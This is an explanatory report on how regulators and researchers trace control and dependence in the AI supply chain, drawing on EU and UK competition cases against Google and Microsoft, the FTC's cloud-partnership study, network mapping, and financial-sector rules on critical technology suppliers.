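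Even the wording of a contract would not show whether one company controls access to the data. Reddit licensed its posts to Google and, a few months later, to OpenAI, so neither had exclusive access. But in mid-2024 Reddit blocked crawlers that had no agreement with it, and for a time Google was the only major search engine showing new Reddit posts. Other search engines had lost access, although Reddit said the block was unrelated to its Google deal. An investigator therefore needs to know who else asked for the data and what terms they were offered.

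Listed companies generally have to disclose a contract only if it matters to their investors. A $1 million licence for the best archive of a rare language could be decisive for a small developer but never appear in a filing.

A company can also get exclusive access without buying a licence. The European Commission's *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google* describes an example on YouTube, where people who upload videos must let Google train AI on them without being paid, while YouTube's policies bar rival developers from training on the same videos. A list of licensing deals would not show this arrangement, because it rests on terms that every uploader accepts.

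### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content used to train them. On the form the Commission issued in July 2025, companies list the main public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. Companies also have to state whether they used licensed, user or synthetic data.

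The summary reveals shared sources better than exclusive ones. A company has to state whether it has licences from rights holders, but it need not name those holders or say whether a licence is exclusive. A developer could therefore fill in the form correctly without revealing that it alone has access to an essential archive. The size bands are also very wide. One runs from a billion to 10 trillion tokens of text, so the amounts used by two companies in that band could differ by a factor of thousands.

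The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Models that were already on the market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply. So at the end of 2026, an investigator who finds a summary missing has to check the model's release date before concluding that there is a breach.

Outsiders cannot inspect a company's training data, so they can test its summary of that data only indirectly. A website's logs would show how much the company's crawler had downloaded. If a heavily crawled site is missing from the summary's list of sites, the owner has reason to ask why, though the company may have discarded the pages before training.

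### Can a publisher refuse Google?

The European Commission's case against Google is a direct test of control over data. *EU opens antitrust inquiry over Google's AI search summaries* (Sinico, 2025) reports that the case opened on 9 December 2025. It mainly concerns two features of Google's search engine. AI Overviews puts a generated summary above the usual links, and AI Mode answers questions like a chatbot. The Commission is investigating whether Google based these features on publishers' content without appropriate payment, and whether publishers could refuse only by losing access to Google Search. If so, Google may have abused a dominant position.

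The publishers own the articles, so a register of data ownership would list them as controlling the data. But their right to refuse use of the articles gave them little control in practice if refusing meant disappearing from the search engine that brought them readers.

Google responded on 3 June 2026 with *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, which announced a setting that lets owners keep a site out of Google's AI features. Google says it will not use that choice to rank the site in ordinary results, but the site will get no visits from the AI features. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* adds that Google includes every site by default and at first offered the setting to only some owners.

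Suppose, for example, that AI answers divert 40,000 visits a month that a publisher would otherwise get from Google, while links in those answers send the publisher 10,000.

| Situation | Monthly visits from Google |
|---|---|
| Google shows no AI answers | 130,000 |
| Google shows AI answers that use the publisher's articles | 100,000 |
| The publisher alone opts out of AI answers | 90,000 |
| The publisher leaves Google Search | 0 |

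Before the new setting, this publisher would have lost 100,000 visits a month by refusing. Now it would lose 10,000, if Google keeps its word about rankings. But opting out does not bring back the 40,000 diverted readers, because Google can write the same answer from other outlets' reports. The publisher does best by staying in, even though it would have 30,000 more visits if every outlet refused and the answers disappeared. Publishers would find it hard to organise such a boycott, and agreeing to one might break competition law.

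Google loses almost nothing when one ordinary news site refuses to share its articles, but it would lose more if the site had the only account of an important story. A publisher's power therefore depends on how easily Google can replace each article. The same newspaper may have strong control over its investigations and almost none over its weather reports.

Publishers may lose more or less than in the example. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that a site that opts out may lose visibility in the part of the page that users increasingly see first. As AI answers take up more of the page, publishers that opt out lose more, even if Google never penalises them.

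#### What the British rules add

The UK's CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in search in October 2025. On the day Google announced its new setting, the CMA required Google to offer publishers such a choice. The requirement covers grounding and training, including outside search. Google may not downgrade a site in ordinary results for refusing. The CMA also barred Google from retaliating abroad, since publishers might fear being pushed down the results in other countries.

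Publishers will be able to make the choice page by page, which matters because their exclusive stories give them the most leverage. A newspaper could withhold an investigation but still include its routine news. Google objected that page-level control would require constant re-crawling and confuse users, but later told the CMA that it was feasible within nine months. The main duties took effect in early December 2026, and page-level control is due in March 2027.

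Google also warned the CMA that letting publishers refuse training and grounding separately outside search would allow them to free-ride, keeping the traffic from AI products while withholding the content that makes those products possible. The CMA did not require that option, saying it had seen no evidence that it was necessary. Google's argument has some merit, but it assumes that traffic compensates publishers for their content, and publishers complain that this traffic is shrinking.

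Even under the British rules, Google can still use some content from publishers that have opted out. It does not have to remove articles from models that it has already trained on them. It may not pay someone else to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use the site's content if it appears in an open-source dataset. Publishers asked the CMA to close this gap, but it declined because such datasets are open to everyone. That reasoning is sound for competition between developers, but publishers still cannot stop Google from using their content this way.

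Many publishers wanted Google to run separate crawlers for search and AI. The CMA thought this would work about as well as the new controls but cost more. It added that someone would still have to monitor Google's internal systems to check what happened to the pages. That is right, but separate crawlers would have let outside researchers read each site's choice in its robots.txt file.

#### Measuring the cost of refusal

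A publisher cannot weigh the choice without knowing how many visits the AI features bring. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced reports on impressions, the number of times a site appears in an AI feature. The publisher in the example could not tell from impressions alone whether it stood to lose 10,000 visits or 1,000. The CMA's draft rules also listed clicks and the share of impressions that lead to a click, and the final rules require detailed figures on how users engage with a publisher's content.

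Even perfect click figures would leave out people who never clicked through to a news site. Investigators could estimate how many there are in France, where Google launched its AI answers only on 22 July 2026. For example, if visits from Google to French news sites then fell by 20%, while visits from Google to similar sites in a country where its AI answers had not changed fell by 5%, the launch would plausibly account for the other 15 percentage points. Investigators would have to allow for big news events and other changes to Google's results page.

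*Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) reports that five French publishing and digital-marketing associations complained to the Commission on 29 October and promised documentary evidence. Their public statement gives no traffic figures, so outsiders cannot yet make this comparison from it.

In a July 2026 questionnaire, the Commission asked publishers whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision (The Express Tribune, *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). The replies, due by 28 August, could decide whether the Commission accepts Google's solution. Because the publishers want to be paid, the Commission will need traffic data to check their answers. As of early December 2026, the case remains open with no legal deadline, and Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide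 annual revenue.

A French press association has separately asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for AI Overviews (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). That route may be narrow, because national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the same conduct once the Commission opens a case.

The CMA plans to monitor how many publishers use the controls. Low use could mean that publishers are satisfied or that they are trapped, and low switching between clouds is ambiguous in the same way. The CMA will also track Google's payments to publishers, which should be more informative. If publishers can credibly refuse, Google has a reason to pay them to stay, although it might also pay to avoid a lawsuit.

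## How are influence through contracts and investments found?

Shareholder records list who owns a company and who can vote, but not the influence a supplier can have through its contracts. Amazon and Google, for example, reportedly hold only non-voting shares in Anthropic, so by those records neither has a say in what Anthropic does. But Anthropic owns very few of the chips it uses and rents many of them from these two investors.

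This influence takes several forms. An exclusivity clause stops a developer from using other clouds or selling its models through them. A minimum-spend clause commits it to buying at least a set amount. Consultation rights let an investor comment on decisions before the developer makes them, while a board seat gives the investor's representative a vote. Cloud credits are prepaid computing that the developer can use only with the company that issued them. Company registers often name the directors but leave out these other arrangements.

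### Investments that return as purchases

Suppose the small developer in the earlier examples sells its cloud company a 10% stake for $20 million and agrees to spend $16 million of that on the company's cloud over four years. If the computing costs the cloud company $8 million to provide, it pays a net $12 million for its shares. The developer has only $4 million to spend elsewhere. A shareholder register would show the 10% stake but not the spending agreement.

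If the developer wanted to leave after a year, it would still owe $12 million. If the cloud company closed the account, the developer would probably owe nothing further. But if the $16 million had come as credits, closing the account would wipe out the unused $12 million, which makes the threat of closure more powerful. The cloud company's shares in the developer weaken that threat, because it would bear part of any damage. If a cut-off halved the developer's value of $200 million, the cloud company's stake would lose $10 million.

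Such arrangements are called circular investment, and the real ones are far larger. The FTC staff study *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists the publicly reported sums. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon.

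Circular investment can serve a legitimate purpose. Developers need computing more than almost anything else, and these deals help start-ups afford it, according to Built In, a technology news site. But the deals also distort other evidence of control. The developer's $16 million counts as cloud revenue, so it raises the cloud company's measured market share even though the cloud company supplied the money. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, warns that circular deals can inflate signals of demand.

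Outsiders often cannot correct for this. According to Quartz (2026), the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, found that companies often disclose the terms poorly and may pledge the same asset more than once.

### What the FTC demanded and what it published

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency make companies answer written questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 the FTC sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. It was studying Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

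The orders required the companies to hand over every agreement between the partners, including side letters (separate documents that add to or change a main contract). The companies also had to provide the subjects and dates of regular meetings, analyses written for senior managers, and documents about exclusivity or privileged access. They had to include whatever they had told other governments about the same matters, which makes it harder to give two regulators different accounts.

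The answers, which came in until September 2024, showed that cloud companies learned and decided much more about their partners than a supplier normally does about a customer. At least one cloud company got advance notice of its partner's important decisions. One developer effectively could not release a new model itself before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not keep a much better version for its own service to attract customers.

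Some cloud companies received confidential financial information from their partners, and one followed its partner's weekly revenue trends. At least one partnership placed employees of one company in the other's teams. A cloud company with this information can estimate how much the developer would lose if the cloud company cut it off.

At least one company had said publicly that its investment and its partner's cloud spending were separate and negotiated by different teams. But the FTC found internal documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked, and one cloud company listed a large spending commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One company also reasoned that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. For the same reason, cutting off a partner would cost the cloud company little, at least while computing is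 scarce.

FTC staff found a clue about switching costs in OpenAI's public code. OpenAI had agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's Azure cloud. A code change from December 2020 was labelled "move to azure", which suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later.

The law requires the FTC to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so the published study is full of blacked-out passages and phrases such as "at least one partnership". It names companies mostly when the press has already reported the fact. The study discloses that a developer accepted limits on releasing its own models, but not whether it was OpenAI or Anthropic. It also reports that some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, without giving their size.

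FTC staff also heard only from the five companies, not from their rivals or smaller developers. The staff did not judge whether the partnerships were illegal or harmed competition.

### Material influence and control

British merger law recognises three levels of control. A company has material influence over another if it can affect the other's policy (its strategy and behaviour in the market), for example by vetoing proposals. It has de facto control if it can determine that policy, and a controlling interest if it has outright legal control. The CMA can review a deal that gives a company any of these levels of control, or moves it from one level to a higher one.

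Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since its first investment in 2019, but by the time of the inquiry the CMA could no longer review how Microsoft had acquired that influence. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) therefore assesses only whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began looking into Microsoft's influence over OpenAI after OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any employee who wanted to follow him. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and OpenAI announced Altman's return four days after his dismissal.

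Internal documents suggested that Microsoft played a smaller role in these events than it had appeared to. It had less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal and very little direct contact with the board afterwards. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff had also played an important part.

Microsoft had few formal rights over OpenAI. Its earlier agreements had allowed it to appoint a director, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped that right. Its supply of computing mattered more. The CMA found that Microsoft could use this supply to put "significant pressure" on OpenAI, and could also influence OpenAI's business through its rights over OpenAI's technology.

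OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither control nor material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used its leverage. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for changing its account, since it was planning a restructuring that affected Microsoft's interests. Internal documents from 2023 are more reliable because many predate the inquiry.

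On 5 March 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not determine its policy. OpenAI had found new investors and made deals that did not suit Microsoft. The CMA gave particular weight to a change in January 2025, during the inquiry, when Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply most of OpenAI's new computing capacity and kept only a right of first refusal. The CMA assessed the partnership "in its current form" and did not say whether Microsoft had de facto control before that change.

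The decision left the CMA without jurisdiction, so the CMA never assessed the partnership's effect on competition. The decision also does not rule out that Microsoft could coerce OpenAI. A supplier can coerce a developer into a particular concession, such as dropping a deal with a rival, without determining the developer's whole policy. The finding of material influence is therefore more useful to an investigator of coercion than the finding that there was no control.

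### How the partnerships have changed

Much of the arrangement that the two authorities studied no longer exists. When OpenAI restructured as a for-profit business in late 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal and OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses Microsoft. In March 2026, Microsoft was reportedly considering legal action over a $50 billion deal between OpenAI and Amazon (Windows Central).

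On 27 April 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms for their partnership. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* says OpenAI can now offer all its products on any cloud. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's technology until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. In return, Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue it earns from reselling OpenAI's products (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026)).

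Microsoft still has some influence over OpenAI. OpenAI's products normally have to appear first on Azure. OpenAI also pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI has committed to spend $250 billion with Microsoft, about 15 times what it reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. An investigator who looked only for exclusivity clauses would now find none for computing and could miss this commitment.

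Anthropic has also added suppliers since the FTC's study. Its agreement to rent xAI's Colossus 1 data centre gives it capacity that neither Amazon nor Google controls.

### A map made from public documents

Cen and colleagues had no power to demand documents, so they built their map of the supply chain from web searches. Each search combined a model provider's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". A language model processed each page twice and recorded who supplies, funds or owns whom, along with the supporting passage. After removing duplicates, rarely mentioned organisations and unclear or ended relationships, they were left with a network of 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

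In a check of 50 random records against the original pages, 45 were right in every field checked, four pages could not be checked, and one record described an established relationship as merely proposed. That is a good result, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could still be around 10%. The check also did not measure how many relationships the software missed.

The map is useful for finding indirect connections. For example, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42 is a founding partner of the investment firm MGX. MGX invested in OpenAI, which buys computing from Microsoft. Each step appeared in a different document. The loop does not prove that the same money went all the way round or that anyone planned the loop.

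Network researchers use several measures of centrality, which is the importance of an organisation's position in a network. The first four measures in the table apply to most kinds of relationship in the map, and the last applies only to supply.

| Measure | What gives an organisation a high score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Links to many others | Google |
| Betweenness | Lying on many of the shortest routes between others | Google |
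| PageRank | Links from organisations that are themselves well connected | OpenAI |
| Two-step descendants | Reaching many others directly or through one intermediary | Nvidia |
| SpringRank | Being far upstream, as a supplier more than a customer | TSMC |

SpringRank treats each supply link as a spring that is at rest when the supplier is one step above its customer. It then gives the organisations the heights that stretch or squash the springs least overall. Suppose A supplies B in nine records and B supplies A in one. If A is d steps above B, the total strain is 9(d − 1)² + (d + 1)², which is lowest when d is 0.8. If three organisations supply one another equally in a circle, they all get the same height.

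TSMC scored 1.60, followed by the chip company Groq and the data-centre company Crusoe. US federal agencies and the US military were near the bottom, and the entry for the United States had the lowest score, −0.79.

These scores describe who supplies whom and do not measure the power to coerce. GMI Cloud, which rents out computing capacity, came fourth despite having many competitors, because SpringRank does not measure how easily customers could replace a supplier. The United States came last because it appears in the supply network mainly as a buyer, even though its export laws can stop other countries from getting advanced chips. Cen and colleagues record regulation as a separate kind of relationship, so anyone investigating state power would have to add it to the analysis.

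The searches start from 36 providers, called seeds, and the choice of seeds also affects the rankings. The 15 organisations with the most links are all seeds. They may well be the most important, but the software also searched for each of them by name every month. A deal between two mineral refiners would appear only if a page about a model provider mentioned it.

SpringRank may have the opposite bias, since none of its top six are seeds. A supplier outside the seed list appears mostly when it sells to a seed, and its own purchases are not recorded, so it looks further upstream than it is. ASML sells TSMC its most advanced lithography machines but is not in the top six. Cen and colleagues could test for both biases by adding chipmakers and refiners to the seeds and checking how much the rankings change.

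The searches were also in English and run from San Francisco, and the software could not open many pages behind paywalls. Private deals are missing. Cen and colleagues count relationships instead of sales, so a $10,000 contract can count as much as a $10 billion one. Measured this way, computing and hardware have an HHI of 0.054, or 540 on the usual scale, which would suggest many competing suppliers. Cen and colleagues expect revenue figures to show more concentration.

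### Microsoft and OpenAI in both kinds of evidence

The public map records an investment by Microsoft in OpenAI in each of the 48 months from November 2022 to October 2026. Journalists kept mentioning earlier investments in months when Microsoft made no new one, so a frequent link may reflect press attention more than new dealings.

Public evidence is much better for following changes. The map contains 35 documents about the partnership from April 2026 alone, more than a year after the CMA closed its case. But Cen and colleagues record each relationship as it stood when the document appeared, so users have to check the dates to know which records are current. For example, one record still lists Microsoft as having exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, while another lists OpenAI as offering its models on Google's cloud.

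| Question | Public documents | Documents the CMA obtained |
|---|---|---|
| How much did Microsoft invest? | More than $13 billion | More than $13 billion, by instalment (some amounts withheld) |
| Did it have a right that it never used? | Only if someone reported it | Yes, to appoint a director |
| Could its supply of computing put pressure on OpenAI? | Commentators could only infer it | Yes, according to internal documents and OpenAI |
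| Did exclusivity end in April 2026? | Yes | Too late for the inquiry |

The biggest difference concerns deals that never happened. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with another company, whose software competed with a Microsoft product, but the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA found this in Microsoft's internal documents, and a search for announced partnerships could not have found it. In its published decision, the CMA withheld the other company's name and did not explain why the plan failed, so outsiders still cannot tell whether Microsoft blocked it.

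## How do users and their supervisors find out how dependent they are?

A cloud company can see that a bank rents 500 servers, but often cannot tell whether the bank uses them to approve payments or to host training videos. The bank knows or can find out, so investigators who start with users can learn what each service is for and how the user would manage without it. Studies of suppliers mostly miss this information.

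Financial supervisors collect evidence of this dependence more systematically than most, because a failure at one technology company could stop many banks at once. They are mainly preparing for accidents, but once a bank knows what it would lose in an accident, it can also estimate what a supplier or a government could threaten it with.

### Three questions about an AI supplier

In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published advice on AI suppliers in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*. The FSB's main questions are how critical a service is, how concentrated its supply is, and how easily a firm could replace the supplier. A service is critical if losing it could seriously damage a firm's viability, its most important operations or its ability to meet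 its legal duties. The answers matter in combination, because a bank can tolerate depending on an irreplaceable supplier for something minor, such as staff quizzes, or on an outside supplier for something critical, such as fraud detection, if ten companies offer interchangeable services.

The FSB distinguishes direct indicators, which measure a vulnerability itself, from proxy indicators, which give only indirect evidence of it. An inventory of a bank's AI applications is a direct indicator of how much AI it uses, while the number of AI patents it files is a proxy. Most of the useful evidence about dependence on suppliers has to come from the firms.

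| Question | Evidence from financial firms | Evidence outsiders can collect |
|---|---|---|
| How critical is the service? | Registers of critical AI services; plans for rescuing or winding up a failing bank | Very little, since public data rarely reveal what an application is for |
| How concentrated is supply? | Number of critical services that rest on one supplier or on connected suppliers | Suppliers' market shares |
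| How replaceable is the supplier? | Estimates of the cost and time of switching | Price and performance of rival AI models |

A bank can't learn much from public rankings about how long it would take to switch to a rival model. The rankings may show that the rival performs almost as well for less money, but the bank also has to test it on its own cases, get it approved and connect it to its systems.

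Counting users is an even weaker way to measure dependence. The European Banking Authority's *Nearly all EU banks use AI* (2026) reports that 99% of banks in the European Economic Area use AI, up 26 percentage points since 2023. A bank that drafts memos with a chatbot and a bank that screens every payment with AI both count as users.

A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) comes closer to measuring dependence. It asked firms who had implemented their AI applications and how important these were. The FSB reports that outside companies had implemented 33% of the applications, up from 17% in 2022, and that firms rated about 16% of these outsourced applications as highly material. So roughly one AI application in 20 was both outsourced and highly material. The top three model suppliers made up 44% of all the model suppliers that firms named, up from 18%.

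The FSB admits large gaps in what authorities know. It surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses. Fewer than half of respondents collected data on AI every year, and none did so more often. The FSB found little sign that authorities were studying in depth how replaceable AI services are, which is the most important question for anyone studying coercion. Authorities also tend to accept firms' own judgements of what is critical. If two banks buy the same model and modify it, one may report it as a third party's model and the other as its own.

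Some banks use pre-trained models without any formal contract, so a search of contracts would miss these models. If a bank has its own copy of the model, this gap matters more for safety than for coercion.

### How DORA turns contracts into a list

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. It makes them record their dependence on suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) outlines how three EU agencies, responsible for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets, used these records:

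1. Each firm keeps a register of its ICT contracts, listing the supplier, the service and the business function that uses it. For critical or important functions, the firm also records key subcontractors, how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether it has an exit plan, and how much harm the end of the service would do.
2. National supervisors collect the registers and pass them to the agencies, which can then see which suppliers appear again and again.
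3. The agencies assess how critical each of these suppliers is, with help from the national supervisors.
4. They notify the suppliers they consider critical, and each supplier can reply with a reasoned statement.
5. The agencies make their final decisions and publish the list.

The law gives the agencies four criteria for the assessment. The first is how a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given the number and size of its customers. The others are how important those customers are to the financial system, how much they rely on the supplier for critical functions (including through subcontractors), and how hard the supplier would be to replace. A company that runs payroll for 400 small brokers might therefore matter less than one that runs payment systems for three large banks.

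The European Supervisory Authorities' *List of designated CTPPs*, published on 18 November 2025, names 19 companies. They include AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, the data-centre company Equinix, the telecoms company Orange, the consultancy Accenture and the financial-data company Bloomberg. At least ten belong to American groups. The list includes no chipmaker and no company that mainly develops AI models. When a bank uses a developer's model through a cloud company, its contract is with the cloud company, and the developer may appear in the register only as a subcontractor, or not at all.

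The agencies then prepared to examine these companies. According to the European Supervisory Authorities' *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026), they made the EBA the lead overseer for every company on the list, set up joint examination teams by the end of 2025 and drafted a plan for 2026, when the companies also began paying for their own oversight. A speaker from a large cloud company, quoted in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), called the change "more evolutionary than revolutionary" for the company, which had prepared for years.

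Financial firms also reported 3,383 major incidents under DORA in 2025, and nearly a third began with a failure at a third party, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. The direct effect on customers was generally limited. The European Central Bank (ECB) traced about one in five cyber incidents at euro-area banks to outside suppliers (EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026)). These figures measure how often suppliers fail, so they leave out any supplier that hasn't failed, however many banks depend on it.

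A company can stop a lot of business even if it is hard to see in bank contracts. A-Team Insight, a trade publication, noticed that some of the most visible failures have involved companies that are not on the list. On the day the agencies published the list, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. Ten days later, a cooling failure at a data centre run by CyrusOne halted futures trading on CME Group's exchanges in the United States.

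DORA gives the overseer fairly strong powers to learn about a supplier and weaker ones to change its behaviour. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and seek fines for refusal, but its recommendations are not binding. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the supplier. Banks would then lose the service that oversight is meant to protect, so the threat is least credible against the suppliers they need most. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) also reports doubts about how much control EU regulators will have over American cloud companies.

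### The British regime

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, normally after the financial regulators recommend them. The legal test, according to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties* (2024), is whether a failure or disruption at the supplier could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how material the services are to essential activities, and how many and what types of firms use them. Unlike DORA, the British criteria do not mention substitutability. The Treasury can still consider it, since losing an irreplaceable supplier would cause more disruption, but the law does not require anyone to estimate how long switching suppliers would take.

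The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee had been monitoring the risk since 2017, but the first designations took effect only on 13 July 2026. They cover subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). Regulators can now require these companies to test how they would cope with disruption, report incidents, assess themselves and undergo outside expert reviews (Compare the Cloud, *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*).

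The EU built its list from firms' registers, while Britain designated its first four companies before improving its data. Starting with these four saved time because they were obvious candidates, and regulators didn't need a register to suspect that banks depend on AWS. British firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. Those reports will be more useful for finding less obvious suppliers.

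AI developers are missing from the British list too. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee called for major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year. It welcomed the four designations in July but said the government might later have to consider specific AI firms, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026).

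### Two suppliers on one cloud

A bank can wrongly believe it has a backup supplier. Suppose a bank screens card payments with two AI suppliers, Alder and Birch. Either could handle all the payments alone, and each is out of service 1% of the time. If their failures were unrelated, both would be down together 0.01% of the time, which is less than an hour a year.

But both companies rent their chips from the same cloud, and faults in that cloud cause half of each company's downtime. Alder and Birch are therefore down together at least 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. The bank can't see this shared dependence in its own contracts, because it has none with the cloud company. The error also affects measures of concentration. If ten such banks divided their spending equally between Alder and Birch, the HHI would be 5,000 at the supplier level and 10,000 at the cloud level.

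DORA registers can expose this overlap because they include the subcontractors behind critical functions. One bank might list Alder and the cloud company's Irish subsidiary, while another might list Birch and the same company's Luxembourg subsidiary. Supervisors would then have to trace both subsidiaries to their parent. The method fails if Alder never tells the bank which cloud it uses, or changes clouds after the bank has filled in the register. The FSB calls these longer supply chains one of the hardest things to assess. They also include chipmakers, which many banks depend on only through the cloud companies that buy the chips.

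How much the overlap matters depends on the kind of interruption. If Alder uses the cloud's data centres in Frankfurt and Birch uses those in Dublin, a fire would probably interrupt only one company's service. But the cloud company could close both accounts at the same time, and a government could order it to. Supervisors worried about accidents should therefore record where the data centres are, while those worried about coercion should record who owns the cloud and whose laws it must obey.

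### An audit of the Dutch government's clouds

Governments depend on cloud companies too, and state auditors can examine contracts that outsiders never see. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported on the Dutch central government's cloud services in *Dark clouds are looming*, published on 15 January 2025. Its auditors interviewed ministry staff and outside experts, and examined three major cloud contracts for safeguards covering digital sovereignty, continuity of service and data integrity.

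Every Dutch ministry was using the cloud. The auditors counted 1,588 services, of which 700 (44%) were based on public cloud services from American companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to DutchNews' *Auditor criticises gov't for not assessing cloud service risks* (2025). The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Dutch central government entered the cloud ill-prepared* (2025) reported that the government had not assessed the risks of two-thirds of its main cloud services, although its own rules required it to. The state secretary responsible agreed with the main conclusion and accepted that supervision had to improve.

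A ministry with no risk assessment had not worked out whether it was unable to switch suppliers, so an outsider could not have found out by asking. The missing assessment does not prove that the ministry was unable to switch. The count of 700 is also a weak measure of dependence, because a survey tool that a ministry could replace in a day counts as much as a case-management system that would take years to replace.

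Better evidence on whether a provider can be replaced came when the Dutch Tax Administration decided, after the audit, to move much of its digital workplace to Microsoft's cloud. The state secretary responsible told parliament that no European alternative met the technical, legal and functional requirements, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch government criticised over reliance on Microsoft cloud*. This is informative because the buyer had to make a real choice, but the ministry also had a decision to defend and had set the requirements itself. An auditor could check which requirements ruled out each alternative and whether the tax office could do without any of them.

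Journalists can make a rougher count from outside. The broadcaster NOS found that at least 1,722 websites of Dutch public bodies and crucial companies depended on an American cloud service (DutchNews' *Dutch government websites still reliant on US cloud services* (2025)). All 12 provinces and all but one local authority used such services. NOS covered many organisations outside central government, but a count of websites misses internal systems. Exposure also varies, since a site that uses an American service for its map is less exposed than one that runs entirely on an American cloud.

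The Netherlands Court of Audit's earlier work suggests that voluntary disclosure would not have replaced the audit. For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court asked 70 government organisations about their AI systems and learned of 433, but only 5% of these, about 22, were in the government's public Algorithm Register. The auditors also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk, which is a reason to doubt the self-reported ratings that financial authorities use.

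### Rehearsing an exit

All of these records contain predictions about what would happen if a service stopped. An organisation can test those predictions by trying to leave the service. DORA requires firms to have and test exit plans for services that support critical or important functions. British supervisors also expect banks to plan for a stressed exit, in which a supplier fails or withdraws suddenly.

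The cheapest test is a meeting at which staff talk through the plan for moving to another cloud. They may discover that nobody knows who holds the encryption keys, but they won't learn how long the move would take. Restoring a copy of the data on another cloud is a better test, and running real customers' requests there for a weekend is better still. In a strict rehearsal, staff also lose access to the old cloud's login system, backups and support desk, because otherwise they may rely on the old supplier without noticing.

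Switching to another AI model can be harder than it looks. A programmer may need only an hour to redirect a bank's requests from one language model to another, but the bank may then need weeks to check whether the new model flags the same suspicious payments and follows the same instructions. The bank could switch faster if it kept an already tested open-weight model on its own machines. This backup could be worse than the model it replaced, because the bank would need it only until it found something better.

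Even a realistic rehearsal of switching cloud providers usually involves one firm at a time. Suppose ten banks each need 1,000 AI chips in an emergency and a rival cloud has 3,000 to spare. Every bank could pass its test, because the rival has room for any one of them, but only three could move at once. Supervisors can spot the shortfall by adding up the capacity that all the exit plans assume, whereas the banks do not see each other's plans. If a coercer targeted just one bank, though, the individual test would be the right one.

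### The AWS outage as an accidental test

An AWS outage on 20 October 2025 was an unplanned test of how much thousands of organisations depended on AWS. It began when two automated processes interfered with each other and left a database service in Virginia without a working internet address. Other AWS services that relied on the database also failed, and full recovery took about 15 hours. The outage took down the AI search company Perplexity and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and disrupted Lloyds Bank and the tax authority's website in Britain.

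Investigators could learn about dependence from who the outage affected. A fault in Virginia caused trouble for British customers of a British bank, which would not have been predictable from a list of the bank's local data centres. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* cites the outage to show how deeply British finance depends on a few suppliers.

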